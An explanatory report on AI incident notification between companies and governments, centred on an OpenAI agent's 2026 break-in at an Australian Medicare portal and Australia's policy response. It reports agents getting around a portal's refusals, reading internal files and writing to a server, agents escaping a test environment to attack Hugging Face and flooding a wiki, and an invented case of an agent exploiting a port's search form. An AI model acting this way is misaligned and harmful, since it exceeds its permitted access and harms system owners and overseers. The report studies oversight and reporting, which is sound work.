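# How AI companies and governments coordinate external communication and incident reporting

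## Who speaks for an AI company, and to which outside bodies?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Its engineers tell other firms about flaws in their software, its researchers publish findings, its lawyers answer regulators and its executives meet ministers. Each of these routes is an external channel, a regular way for someone in an organisation to pass information or make promises to an outside body. Governments likewise divide the job of receiving these communications among cyber security agencies, regulators, police forces and ministers' offices.

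This arrangement came under strain in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser) got into other organisations' computers during training and testing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about such incidents. When many people speak for one company, a warning can arrive late or reach the wrong office, and one department can promise something another will not deliver. Dividing communication among several people also has advantages, since a security engineer can explain a software flaw better than a lobbyist can. The question is when this division causes harm and how to reduce it.

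The public record seems fullest for OpenAI. Other developers have comparable departments with different names. Anthropic, for example, sent its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, to the same Australian inquiry.

### Notification, disclosure and two kinds of incident

Notification means telling an affected party or an authority about an incident, usually in confidence. An affected party is an organisation or person whose systems, data or interests the incident touched. Public disclosure means publishing an account of the incident. A company can do either without the other. For example, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reports go to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities but not to the public.

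A security incident compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data. In a misalignment incident, an AI system takes actions that its developer or user did not intend. A thief who copies a customer database causes only a security incident. If an agent hides a mistake from its user, that is a misalignment incident but not a security incident. An agent that breaks into a server to look up an answer causes both.

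Staff choose the channel based on how they label an event. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI treated this as a security incident and made it public. Weeks earlier its agents had filled a dormant German wiki with thousands of posts, but OpenAI acknowledged that episode only in September, after outside researchers had published it. OpenAI explained that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). But the wiki had a moderator, who had started deleting the posts in June, so there was an affected party to notify regardless of how OpenAI labeled the episode.

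### The company's side

The security team knows about break-ins and software flaws, both in the company's own systems and in other people's products. It normally talks to its counterparts at software vendors or national computer emergency response teams. By custom they follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder privately tells a system's owner about a flaw and the two agree when to publish it. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each report, and a program manager keeps the records and deals with the vendor. The report is preferably sent to the vendor's security mailbox. OpenAI sets no strict publication dates and says the policy creates no contract.

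Safety researchers know what the models did in training and testing, and can best guess why. They mostly address other researchers, through papers and system cards (the documents a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests). Since September 2026, any OpenAI employee may also flag a possible misalignment incident for review, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Researchers can promise publication, sometimes with a target date. Their remarks can also reach people outside research. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed, and a legislator could quote that to the company's lobbyists.

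Misuse and user-safety teams monitor how customers use the product, so they hold information about named individuals that few others have. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a Canadian teenager's account for "furtherance of violent activities". According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but judged that the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It banned the account instead. The following February the teenager allegedly killed eight people in and near a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

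OpenAI set a high threshold for police referrals because an unannounced police visit can distress the account holder and referrals raise privacy concerns, the company said in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI had the shooter's chats, while the police knew that she had a history of mental health problems and had removed guns from her home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures*. OpenAI has since changed its criteria and says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) repeats the company's figure without a breakdown. A misuse team can apply a threshold to a case, but promising a new one presumably takes someone more senior.

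Lawyers deal with regulators, attorneys general and courts, and they know which statutes an event may involve. In the United States, one AI incident can concern the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department and state authorities, as the broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026. The FTC can pursue a company for misrepresenting the safety of its systems, so lawyers have good reason to treat colleagues' blog posts and press officers' reassurances as possible evidence. California's attorney general, for example, had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena when Duball wrote *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* in October. Lawyers avoid promises where they can, but what they file with a regulator commits the company. The legal entity responsible can also depend on the jurisdiction.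 Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with California's frontier AI law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU code.

Government-affairs staff know what officials want and which laws are coming. OpenAI has at least four senior people doing this work. Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, has set out the company's support for federal testing of advanced models, and Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the US defense secretary, leads its national security strategic initiatives, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ann O'Leary, vice-president of global policy, writes to Canadian ministers. Sasha Baker, head of national security policy, appeared with Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco to announce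 an offer of cyber-defence tools, according to a September 2026 OpenAI post.

These people make or announce many of the company's promises to governments, such as access to a product, support for a bill, or limits on military use. Such promises can turn an agency that receives incident reports into a customer. OpenAI says in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it has given its cyber models to the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Such an agency might get a product from the policy team and, a week later, an incident report from the security team.

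Press officers know the approved wording and talk to journalists, but they ought to promise nothing new. Journalists can also alert the company to a problem, and OpenAI lists the press among the sources from which it may first learn of an incident. Executives can promise anything the company can do, but they probably know the least about the logs. Outsiders go to executives when lower-level contacts haven't given them a satisfactory response. Australia's prime minister complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about an agent's break-in at a Medicare statistics portal, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

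Everyone else is supposed to avoid discussing company matters with outsiders. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct. Except where whistleblower law protects outside disclosure, an engineer who notices something worrying has to report it to one of the departments above and hope that the department passes it on.

### The other side

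Outside bodies differ just as much in what they know and what they can offer. The usual pattern, with exceptions in every country, looks like this:

| Outside body | What it knows | Whom it usually deals with | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected party | Its own systems and logs; often nothing about the incident until someone calls | Security team | To fix the flaw, share logs, hold off publishing |
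| Cyber security agency | Attacks on many victims | Security team, national security policy staff | Technical help, but no immunity from prosecution |
| AI safety institute | How models behave and how to test them | Safety researchers | Testing and advice, seldom enforcement |
| Regulator or attorney general | The law and the company's earlier filings | Lawyers | How it will use its own powers, but no one else's |
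| Police | Individuals' histories, weapons, earlier complaints | Misuse team, lawyers | To look into a referral |
| Minister's office | Political priorities and whatever officials have briefed | Government affairs, executives | To propose legislation or hold it back |
| Legislature | What witnesses and documents reveal | Executives | Very little in advance; it can summon, question and legislate |

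These bodies may not share information with one another. The taskforce that Australia formed after the Medicare breach drew on six of them, from the prime minister's department to the agency that runs the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A company's confidential messages may also become public. A minister later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and texts about the same breach, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

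### Reporting, promising and bargaining

A company can use any of these channels to report facts, make commitments or negotiate. A commitment is a statement to an outside body of what the company will do, whether or not the law enforces it. These three tasks suit different people. Someone who reports facts should work directly with the logs and be free to say "we think so, but we are still checking"; she can correct a mistake the next day. Someone who makes commitments needs authority over the staff who will have to keep them, and a record of what colleagues have already promised. A negotiator needs a mandate and often has reason to withhold information, a habit that would make someone worse at reporting facts.

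A single letter can report facts, make commitments and bargain. On 26 February 2026, two days after Canadian ministers had summoned OpenAI's staff over Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary wrote to Evan Solomon, the AI minister. She reported that the suspect had opened a second account after the ban, and she committed OpenAI to, among other things, direct contact with Canadian police and better detection of repeat offenders. She was also bargaining, since the justice minister had threatened legislation. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. The policy team may have made the commitments before the people who would carry them out were ready, or two days may have been too short to produce a plan.

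In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tries to separate three activities: continuously exchanging safety knowledge, formally reporting a defined event to an authority, and containing the damage. These distinctions are useful because, for instance, the Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. But they don't cover the promises companies make to outside bodies or their bargaining with them, which need separate treatment.

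### One incident, four versions

In an invented case, a developer's agent has to find out during an overnight test how many ferries a foreign port handled last year. The port's website blocks the request. The agent finds a badly written search form, uses it to read files on the port's server, copies a staff rota along with the ferry figures, and returns its answer. An employee notices this in the logs three weeks later.

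If a security engineer takes the case, the port receives a report that its search form has a flaw, with steps to reproduce it and an offer of help. The port's technicians learn how to fix the form, but may not realise that somebody's AI has already used the flaw. A safety researcher treats the agent's response to a refusal as a research finding, because the agent saw the refusal as an obstacle, and saves it for the next system card, probably without naming the port. The company's lawyer sees possible unauthorised access under foreign law, personal data in the rota, and perhaps a reporting clock (the time a rule allows between a starting event, such as discovery, and the report). She wants everyone to preserve the logs and write nothing careless. The head of government affairs, who has been courting the same country's ministers about a data centre, wants to call the minister before a newspaper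 does, which would make the ferry figures a diplomatic matter.

All four accounts can be accurate, but each leaves out something that another recipient needs. The order also matters, because once the flaw report has gone out, the minister will ask why a port technician knew before she did. Much depends on whether the employee who read the logs escalates the matter to someone with authority over all four departments. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* shows a real counterpart to the flaw report, an OpenAI email about the Medicare portal that opened by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability".

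### Contact, spokesperson, decision-maker

An obvious remedy is a single point of contact, meaning one named office or person through which an organisation sends or receives all messages of a given kind. The contact doesn't need the sole right to speak for the organisation, as a single spokesperson has, or the power to settle what it will do and promise, as a single decision-maker has, though people easily confuse these roles. OpenAI's program manager for vulnerability reports, for example, keeps records and deals with vendors, a job that requires no authority over what the company promises a government. O'Leary spoke for the company in Canada, but an outsider cannot tell from her letter how much of its content she had the authority to decide.

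In practice, too, a company can have one arrangement without the other. It can have one contact and ten speakers, provided that the contact logs what each speaker said and checks that the right office received it. It can also have one disciplined spokesperson and no working contact. Its statements will then be consistent, but a hospital whose server is under attack from the company's agent will have nobody to call.

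Reports differ on how many contacts OpenAI promised Canadian law enforcement. The account that The Straits Times carried quotes "a direct point of contact", while BetaKit's account of the same letter uses the plural. If there are several contacts, someone has to make sure that each knows what the others have heard. According to Information Age, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that the company should go through "all the right channels" so that several parts of government know what is happening, which is a reason to notify more than one recipient. A single contact at the company could do that with a good list of whom to tell, but a single government mailbox would work only if someone there read it promptly and forwarded what arrived.

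## What happened when OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal breach?

In September 2026 OpenAI sent a warning to a mailbox of this kind at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The warning was about an OpenAI agent that had got into one of the agency's websites three months earlier. Few incidents that year are as well documented on the recipient's side. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled the officials' emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, and Information Age used them to reconstruct most of the affair, often to the minute. OpenAI's side is documented only by a few dates, the email itself, and what the company said once the affair was public.

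### From the test run to the email

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal researchers use to look up aggregate figures. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals, read both public and internal files, and wrote files to a server. This happened at about 4 to 5am on Friday 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California, which probably explains the earlier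 date in many reports.

Neither the Australian government nor OpenAI noticed the breach when it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that investigators would look into why the government's systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed at the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had written up the Medicare incident by 12 August.

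That "by" means OpenAI could have discovered the breach earlier. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of Guardian Australia's reporting, puts the discovery almost a month before 1 September, so probably in early August. The breach may therefore have gone unnoticed for less than the 54 days between the access and the written record, and OpenAI may have known about it for longer than the 29 days between the record and the email.

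OpenAI told journalists it had been "validating and investigating the facts" during those 29 days, ITPro reported. Kwon similarly told the inquiry that staff wanted to understand more before they spoke to the affected parties. He added that the company had since learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age.

Checking first is reasonable, because a company that reports every odd line in its logs will send agencies chasing false alarms, and they will soon ignore its reports. But in this case the checking didn't produce a reliable account. According to the email of 10 September, OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. On 29 September OpenAI wrote that the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises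 for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. The review may have continued and found more, or two teams may have used the word "credentials" differently. Either way, a month of validation had not settled whether the model obtained credentials. The portal's owner urgently needed to know, because an intruder with valid credentials may be able to return. OpenAI could have sent an equally uncertain account in August and labelled it as uncertain.

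### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September, which was mid-morning on Wednesday in San Francisco. It went to an address where the agency takes security tips from the public. The company's security team described in five paragraphs what the model had done, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Staff check that inbox once a day, but nobody picked the message up on Thursday. The cyber security team found it at 2.12pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived. A daily check should catch an email within about 24 hours, so either someone overlooked it on Thursday or the "daily sweep" was less regular than its name suggests. The team began triage just before the weekend.

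On Monday 14 September the team started testing whether the weakness was real. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, warned other technology executives of "a potential vulnerability". His wording followed the opening of the email, which announced a security vulnerability but went on to say that an OpenAI model had already been inside the server. Analysts in the agency's round-the-clock operations centre continued overnight and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday with the help of penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission.

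The agency then escalated the incident and rated its impact "low". At 5.26pm it told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the digital intelligence agency whose cyber security centre receives such reports, and at 6pm it took the portal offline. ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian team on Wednesday to find out more about what the model had been doing.

The news reached the minister more slowly. Executives decided on Wednesday that McDonald would tell Gallagher's office the next day, as part of a "regular catchup". When he did, the minister requested an urgent formal meeting. The incident had waited for a routine meeting, presumably because the people below her had rated it low. That Thursday, ASD helped schedule a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for the following Tuesday. This was twelve days after OpenAI had first offered a briefing, though Services Australia spoke with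 the company several times before the call.

By Friday evening Gallagher's office had a written submission to circulate. It called the incident "low impact", said the breach had no regulatory implications, and said there was no evidence that anyone's personal information, credentials "or data" had been accessed, altered or deleted. Read literally, that was more reassuring than OpenAI's email, in which the company had admitted that the model read internal files. Services Australia's team was still checking the logs that day to see whether the model had done anything beyond what OpenAI described.

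On Saturday 19 September Gallagher's team told the offices of Albanese, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and several other ministers. At 4.24pm a staffer in her office texted McDonald to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched earlier in the year. He replied that he had not, because the effort so far had gone into "verification, mitigation and hunt". The staffer suggested sending the Institute some advice on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". But the Institute's general manager contacted McDonald soon afterwards, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator and her office also heard that day. The government's specialists on how AI models behave were among the last to be brought in, and they were brought in at least partly because a staffer expected to be asked when they had been told.

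McDonald's reason for not telling the Institute is similar to Kwon's reason for not telling Services Australia. Both organisations wanted to be sure before they passed the matter on. Services Australia has the better excuse, because it was checking a stranger's claim about its own system and a public inbox presumably attracts many reports that turn out to be wrong. It also informed ASD about four days after opening the email. However, IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings* describes an earlier audit in which the Australian National Audit Office judged the design of the agency's incident management and response procedures only "partly effective".

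### How much could a better contact point have saved?

From the access to the Saturday on which the Prime Minister's office heard, 92 days passed. (Press reports of 84 days count from the Californian date of the access to the arrival of the email.)

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who could have acted | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days | OpenAI, which had the logs; Services Australia, which had the server | Closer monitoring of test runs, or an alarm on the portal |
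| 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days | OpenAI | A decision or a rule to notify before the facts were complete |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, then the minister's office | Faster reading, and a list of whom to tell |

A staffed inbox would have saved the 36 hours that the email went unread, less than 2 per cent of the total. It might have saved more time indirectly, because validation took two working days once it started. If somebody had opened the email on Thursday morning, the agency might have confirmed the weakness on Friday and taken the portal down before the weekend, four days sooner than it did. A more ambitious arrangement would have a central government contact forward every such notice to ASD, the Institute and the relevant ministers on arrival. That could have saved almost all of the nine days, or about a tenth of the total.

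Neither arrangement would have shortened the 83 days before the email, unless OpenAI delayed partly because it had no obvious person to notify. That is conceivable, since a security engineer who knows a counterpart at ASD by name can call about something odd in the logs without writing a formal notice. But Kwon attributed the delay to wanting more facts, and OpenAI already had a team in Australia. A named contact inside OpenAI with a duty to notify within a fixed number of days might have made a large difference, though mostly because of the deadline.

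Some days of the delay also mattered more than others. For at least 34 days, from 12 August until the portal went offline on 15 September, OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government server that was still open to anyone else who found it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said that the time between someone detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it used to be about two and a half years and is now about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if that figure is only roughly right, a month of silence about an open weakness was a serious risk. The portal had been offline for four days by the time the Prime Minister's office heard, so the last part of the delay mainly left ministers less time to prepare and deprived other agencies of an early prompt to check their own systems.

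Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* names three other bodies whose sites OpenAI's models may have interacted with: the health and welfare institute that the agent had tried first, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department. Marles said in September that these interactions appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. By the October hearing, Information Age counted at least five federal and state websites, some of which held non-public data. OpenAI's review was still running, so the number may well change again.

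The harm in this case was small. Albanese described the harm to personal privacy as minor, and Gallagher asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site. A similar delay involving a hospital's systems could have done far more harm.

### Conversations that missed each other

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles, who is also defence minister, in person on 1 September, while the company's security team was validating the breach. The meeting took place nine days before the email, and Antena 3 reports that the breach did not come up. By then, the security team had had a written record of it for at least 20 days.

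The published accounts of the meeting don't establish whether Altman knew about the breach. He declined to appear at the October hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so legislators could not ask him there. Either he knew and didn't tell the deputy prime minister about an intrusion into a government server, or nobody had checked the company's open incidents for Australian ones before the meeting. The second possibility seems at least as likely in a company whose security and government-affairs staff work separately. A company can easily prevent such a lapse by searching its incident list for a country's name before an executive meets that country's ministers.

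Australian officials learned about OpenAI's publication plans from the news. On Friday 18 September, a staffer in Gallagher's office read that, under its new framework for reporting misalignment, OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents and would publish more within six or twelve business days, depending on how much investigation they needed. The staffer asked McDonald whether the Medicare breach fell into either group. McDonald had just spoken with the agency's chief legal counsel about how to approach OpenAI, and he later texted that he would seek an undertaking from the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

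Coordinated vulnerability disclosure normally includes such an agreement, because publicity can attract attackers before the owner has fixed the flaw. But by Friday the portal had been offline for three days, and the staffers were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. McDonald was therefore negotiating with OpenAI over publicity while also establishing the facts with it, and his agency still depended on the company for evidence. He may have handled both well, but the position was awkward, and someone from the minister's office or the legal team could have handled the negotiation instead.

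Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, while he was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. That was four business days after the staffer's email. He criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI notified Australia.

### What OpenAI said and promised

Albanese had a point when he complained about how OpenAI reported the breach, but the company's choice of address wasn't absurd. Its policy for flaws in other people's software prefers the owner's security mailbox, which is where it sent the message. OpenAI's staff appear to have treated the matter like any other flaw they had found, and so wrote a technical message for technical staff. That would have been reasonable if they had only found the flaw, but OpenAI's own agent had used it, so the company should have contacted the government directly.

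According to a source familiar with the incident, cited by Guardian Australia and relayed by Antena 3, OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to produce parts of the email, including some of the wording and the formatting, and people checked the final version. If lawyers helped draft it, at least one department outside security knew about the incident before 10 September and had the chance to ask who else in Australia should be told.

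The same report embarrassed Kwon slightly. Aaron Violi, the opposition's technology spokesman, had asked him at the hearing whether staff had written the email with AI. Kwon had rightly flagged his uncertainty, answering that he didn't think so but would check. The exchange shows the drawback of sending a senior executive to answer for an incident. Kwon could apologise and make promises with authority, but he had to rely on others for the details.

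OpenAI made its first promises in a blog post of 29 September titled "How we will do better for Australia". The Business Times lists dedicated support for the affected agencies, money for government and industry cyber defences from a US$1 billion global fund, and an Australian task force to draw lessons from the incidents. The offers were partly meant to repair OpenAI's relationship with Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* notes that the company is involved in building a huge data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. As reported, none of the three offers set a deadline for telling an agency about a future breach.

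A week later, Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify the relevant parties immediately and keep them updated, The Straits Times reported. He did not give a specific deadline, and OpenAI had taken at least 29 days to report this breach. Anthropic's Dave Orr told the same hearing that his company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' test runs back to November 2025 and adding monitoring during the training of new models. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

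A quick notice after a later incident would be encouraging, but it would not show that OpenAI's new notification practice was responsible, because the company changed its detection at the same time. By October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review, with around 7,000 dedicated processors working through about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. A search on that scale will find incidents sooner, which will shorten the time from event to notice even if staff hold on to each finding for as long as before. Senior people were also paying more attention to Australia than they had in August. Outsiders could judge improvement more fairly by comparing the time from discovery to notice in each incident with the baseline of 29 days, but OpenAI would have to give both dates every time.

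### The rapid review

On the day Albanese's announcement reached Australia, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review. Six days earlier, the ministerial submission had identified no regulatory implications. The review would determine whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing were fit to handle a cyber incident involving AI. PM&C wanted recommendations on matters including what companies must report and by which route, who in government should escalate what to whom, and whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient. The *Terms of Reference* described the event as misaligned activity that resulted in a cyber incident, so PM&C did not have to choose between the two labels.

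On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3, in which the reviewers ask the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that covers both misaligned behaviour and incidents in which agents break into systems. With that scope, a company could not avoid reporting a break-in by calling it a research finding. However, the reviewers ask the government only to consider such a duty, so the recommendation does not create one by itself, and it has no start date.

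In Recommendation 4, the reviewers suggest exploring protections for developers and others who promptly report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" protections. When an organisation tells the authorities about a cyber incident, those protections restrict how they can use the information against it. If a regulator can cite a first report in a later penalty case, a company's lawyers will want to keep the report short and delay it. The proposed protections are meant to weaken that motive, but they may also partly shield a negligent company that reports its own failures. It is also unclear whether they would have made any difference to the Medicare notice, since Kwon did not blame the delay on fear of liability.

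The parliamentary Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which had questioned Kwon, has since proposed a way to limit the penalties that companies risk by reporting incidents. The 46 recommendations in its final report also include clear deadlines for incident reports. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee would stop regulators from imposing penalties based on information that a company had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate for themselves and impose penalties based on what they found. This seems sensible where regulators can find independent evidence, but they might have struggled to do so in the Medicare case, since Kwon conceded that Australia might not have discovered the breach by itself.

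The remedy for the government's own nine-day delay is a promise to clarify when agencies must report and escalate vulnerabilities and incidents. HeadTopics connects this to the four days that Services Australia took to inform ASD. The clarified expectations could cover how often staff must check a public inbox and who receives copies of the messages, though the published summaries don't include those details. According to EconoTimes, the reviewers also recommend AI training for agency staff and fewer internet-accessible government systems, and they ask the bodies responsible for national crisis plans to report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards in those plans.

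The government also announced a new AI safety regulator, which would work with the AI Safety Institute and could impose "significant penalties". Legislation planned for 2027 would require frontier AI companies to notify the government of incidents rapidly, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. The duty to notify would apply to the 29 days after discovery. Only the duties on security controls and risk could shorten the 54 days before it, because a deadline that runs from discovery would not yet have started. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has yet to define an incident, say which companies the law will cover or specify what "rapidly" means. Albanese gave no direct answer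 when asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws, according to Bot Mutiny.

In Recommendation 8, the reviewers ask officials to consider changes to criminal law, including a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because they had received no formal report of a crime, HeadTopics reports. By then the breach had been front-page news for weeks, and both the Prime Minister and his deputy had said it might have broken the law.

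The government has released the review's recommendations but not its findings or the report itself. Services Australia and ASD both took part in the review, which covered events they were involved in, and without the report, readers can't judge how frankly the two agencies described their own conduct. There is a larger gap on OpenAI's side. The tabled papers show the minute at which an official in Canberra sent a text message on a Saturday afternoon, but for the weeks between 12 August and 10 September there is no comparable account of who at OpenAI knew, who wanted to wait, and who eventually decided to send the email.

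## Why does information inside a company reach outside bodies late, partially or not at all?

Outsiders can't see what happened inside OpenAI during those weeks. But large organisations often fail to pass on what some of their staff know, and researchers have studied a few of these failures closely, mostly after a disaster or crisis made the files available. Their work and some laboratory experiments point to five mechanisms that can delay a message to outside bodies, remove parts of it or stop it entirely. All five can operate without anyone lying, and several can affect the same message.

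### The label selects the channel

Once an employee has classified an unusual event as a vulnerability, a research finding or a breach of the terms of use, the department that handles that category takes over. It follows its usual procedure and writes to its usual contacts, and nobody is required to ask which outsiders need to know about this particular event.

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that much of what governments do is the output of organisations following their standard procedures, and that observers go wrong when they treat it as the calculated choice of a single decision-maker. Soviet crews in Cuba, for example, laid out their missile sites as they did at home and at first did little to camouflage them, although the operation depended on secrecy. American analysts recognised the layout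 in photographs. American officials had decided on 4 October to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but it did not fly until 14 October, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were arguing over who should fly it.

Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond objected in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that Allison made routines look too rigid, since simple procedures can together produce flexible and even clever behaviour. That seems right, and a company can always write a new procedure, but until it does, its staff will probably handle a new kind of event with a procedure meant for an older kind.

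### Staff wait for complete facts

The first observation of an incident is nearly always incomplete. For example, an engineer sees that an agent reached a server, and her manager reasonably asks whether it read anything. She finds that it did, so he asks whether the files contained personal data. Each question takes a few days to answer, and a month can pass even though nobody decided to delay the report. The delay is probably longer when the recipient is more important, because people check more carefully before writing to a minister than to a fellow engineer.

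Organisations also differ in how much proof they demand before they act on a worry. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. They were expected to make a quantitative case, as was normal in NASA's engineering culture, but their data were patchy. When NASA's managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records and investigators' interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and concluded that the people involved were mostly following their organisations' normal rules for settling a technical argument.

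She also warned about hindsight. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time, so the damage had come to look like an acceptable risk. A log entry from an AI company's test run may likewise look damning months later, though it was one of thousands of oddities at the time.

### The person who meets the outside body has not been told

Executives and lobbyists can pass on only what colleagues have told them. While an incident is open, security teams have good reason to tell few people about it, since each additional person might leak it. A lobbyist who hasn't heard of the incident has no reason to ask about it, so she doesn't mention it when she meets an official. When the official learns of it later, he may conclude that the company was hiding it.

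Vaughan calls the general pattern "structural secrecy". When an organisation divides its work among specialists, sets rules for what they report upwards and lets each group develop its own technical language, people don't learn things their colleagues know, even if nobody wants to hide anything. At NASA, reports of engineers' findings got shorter at each review before a launch. The senior officials who gave final approval for Challenger's launch didn't hear about the previous evening's argument, because the managers who had taken part considered it settled at their own level.

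In *Boundary Spanning Individuals* (1981), Michael Tushman and Thomas Scanlan mapped who talked to whom about work among the professional staff of a high-technology company. Many employees had frequent contact with outsiders, but those who carried information across the company's boundary had strong connections both outside and inside it. Tushman and Scanlan mainly studied information coming in, so applying their finding to information going out is an inference. If it does hold there, a company gains little from hiring a well-connected former official unless she also talks regularly to the people who read the logs.

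### Caution narrows the message

Internal review can delay an incident report and make the event seem smaller than it did to the engineer who saw it, even if each step is defensible. A lawyer may remove the engineer's guess about the cause because it could be wrong and a plaintiff could quote it. A press officer may change "broke into" to "accessed", and an executive may ask whether the notice can wait until after a product launch.

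People leave out bad news even without legal pressure. *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, describes an experiment in which a participant learned that someone else in the study should phone home about either good or bad news. Participants were less likely to mention which kind of news it was when it was bad, even though they weren't responsible for it, so the usual effect was a less complete message. Staff at an AI company have more to lose than the participants did, but they also have professional duties that the participants didn't, and it isn't obvious which difference matters more.

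In *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read compared the problems that managers in three companies reported having with what their superiors believed those problems were. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less accurately his superior understood his problems, though trust between them weakened the effect. If executives believe problems are less serious than their staff do, they'll pass that belief on to ministers in good faith.

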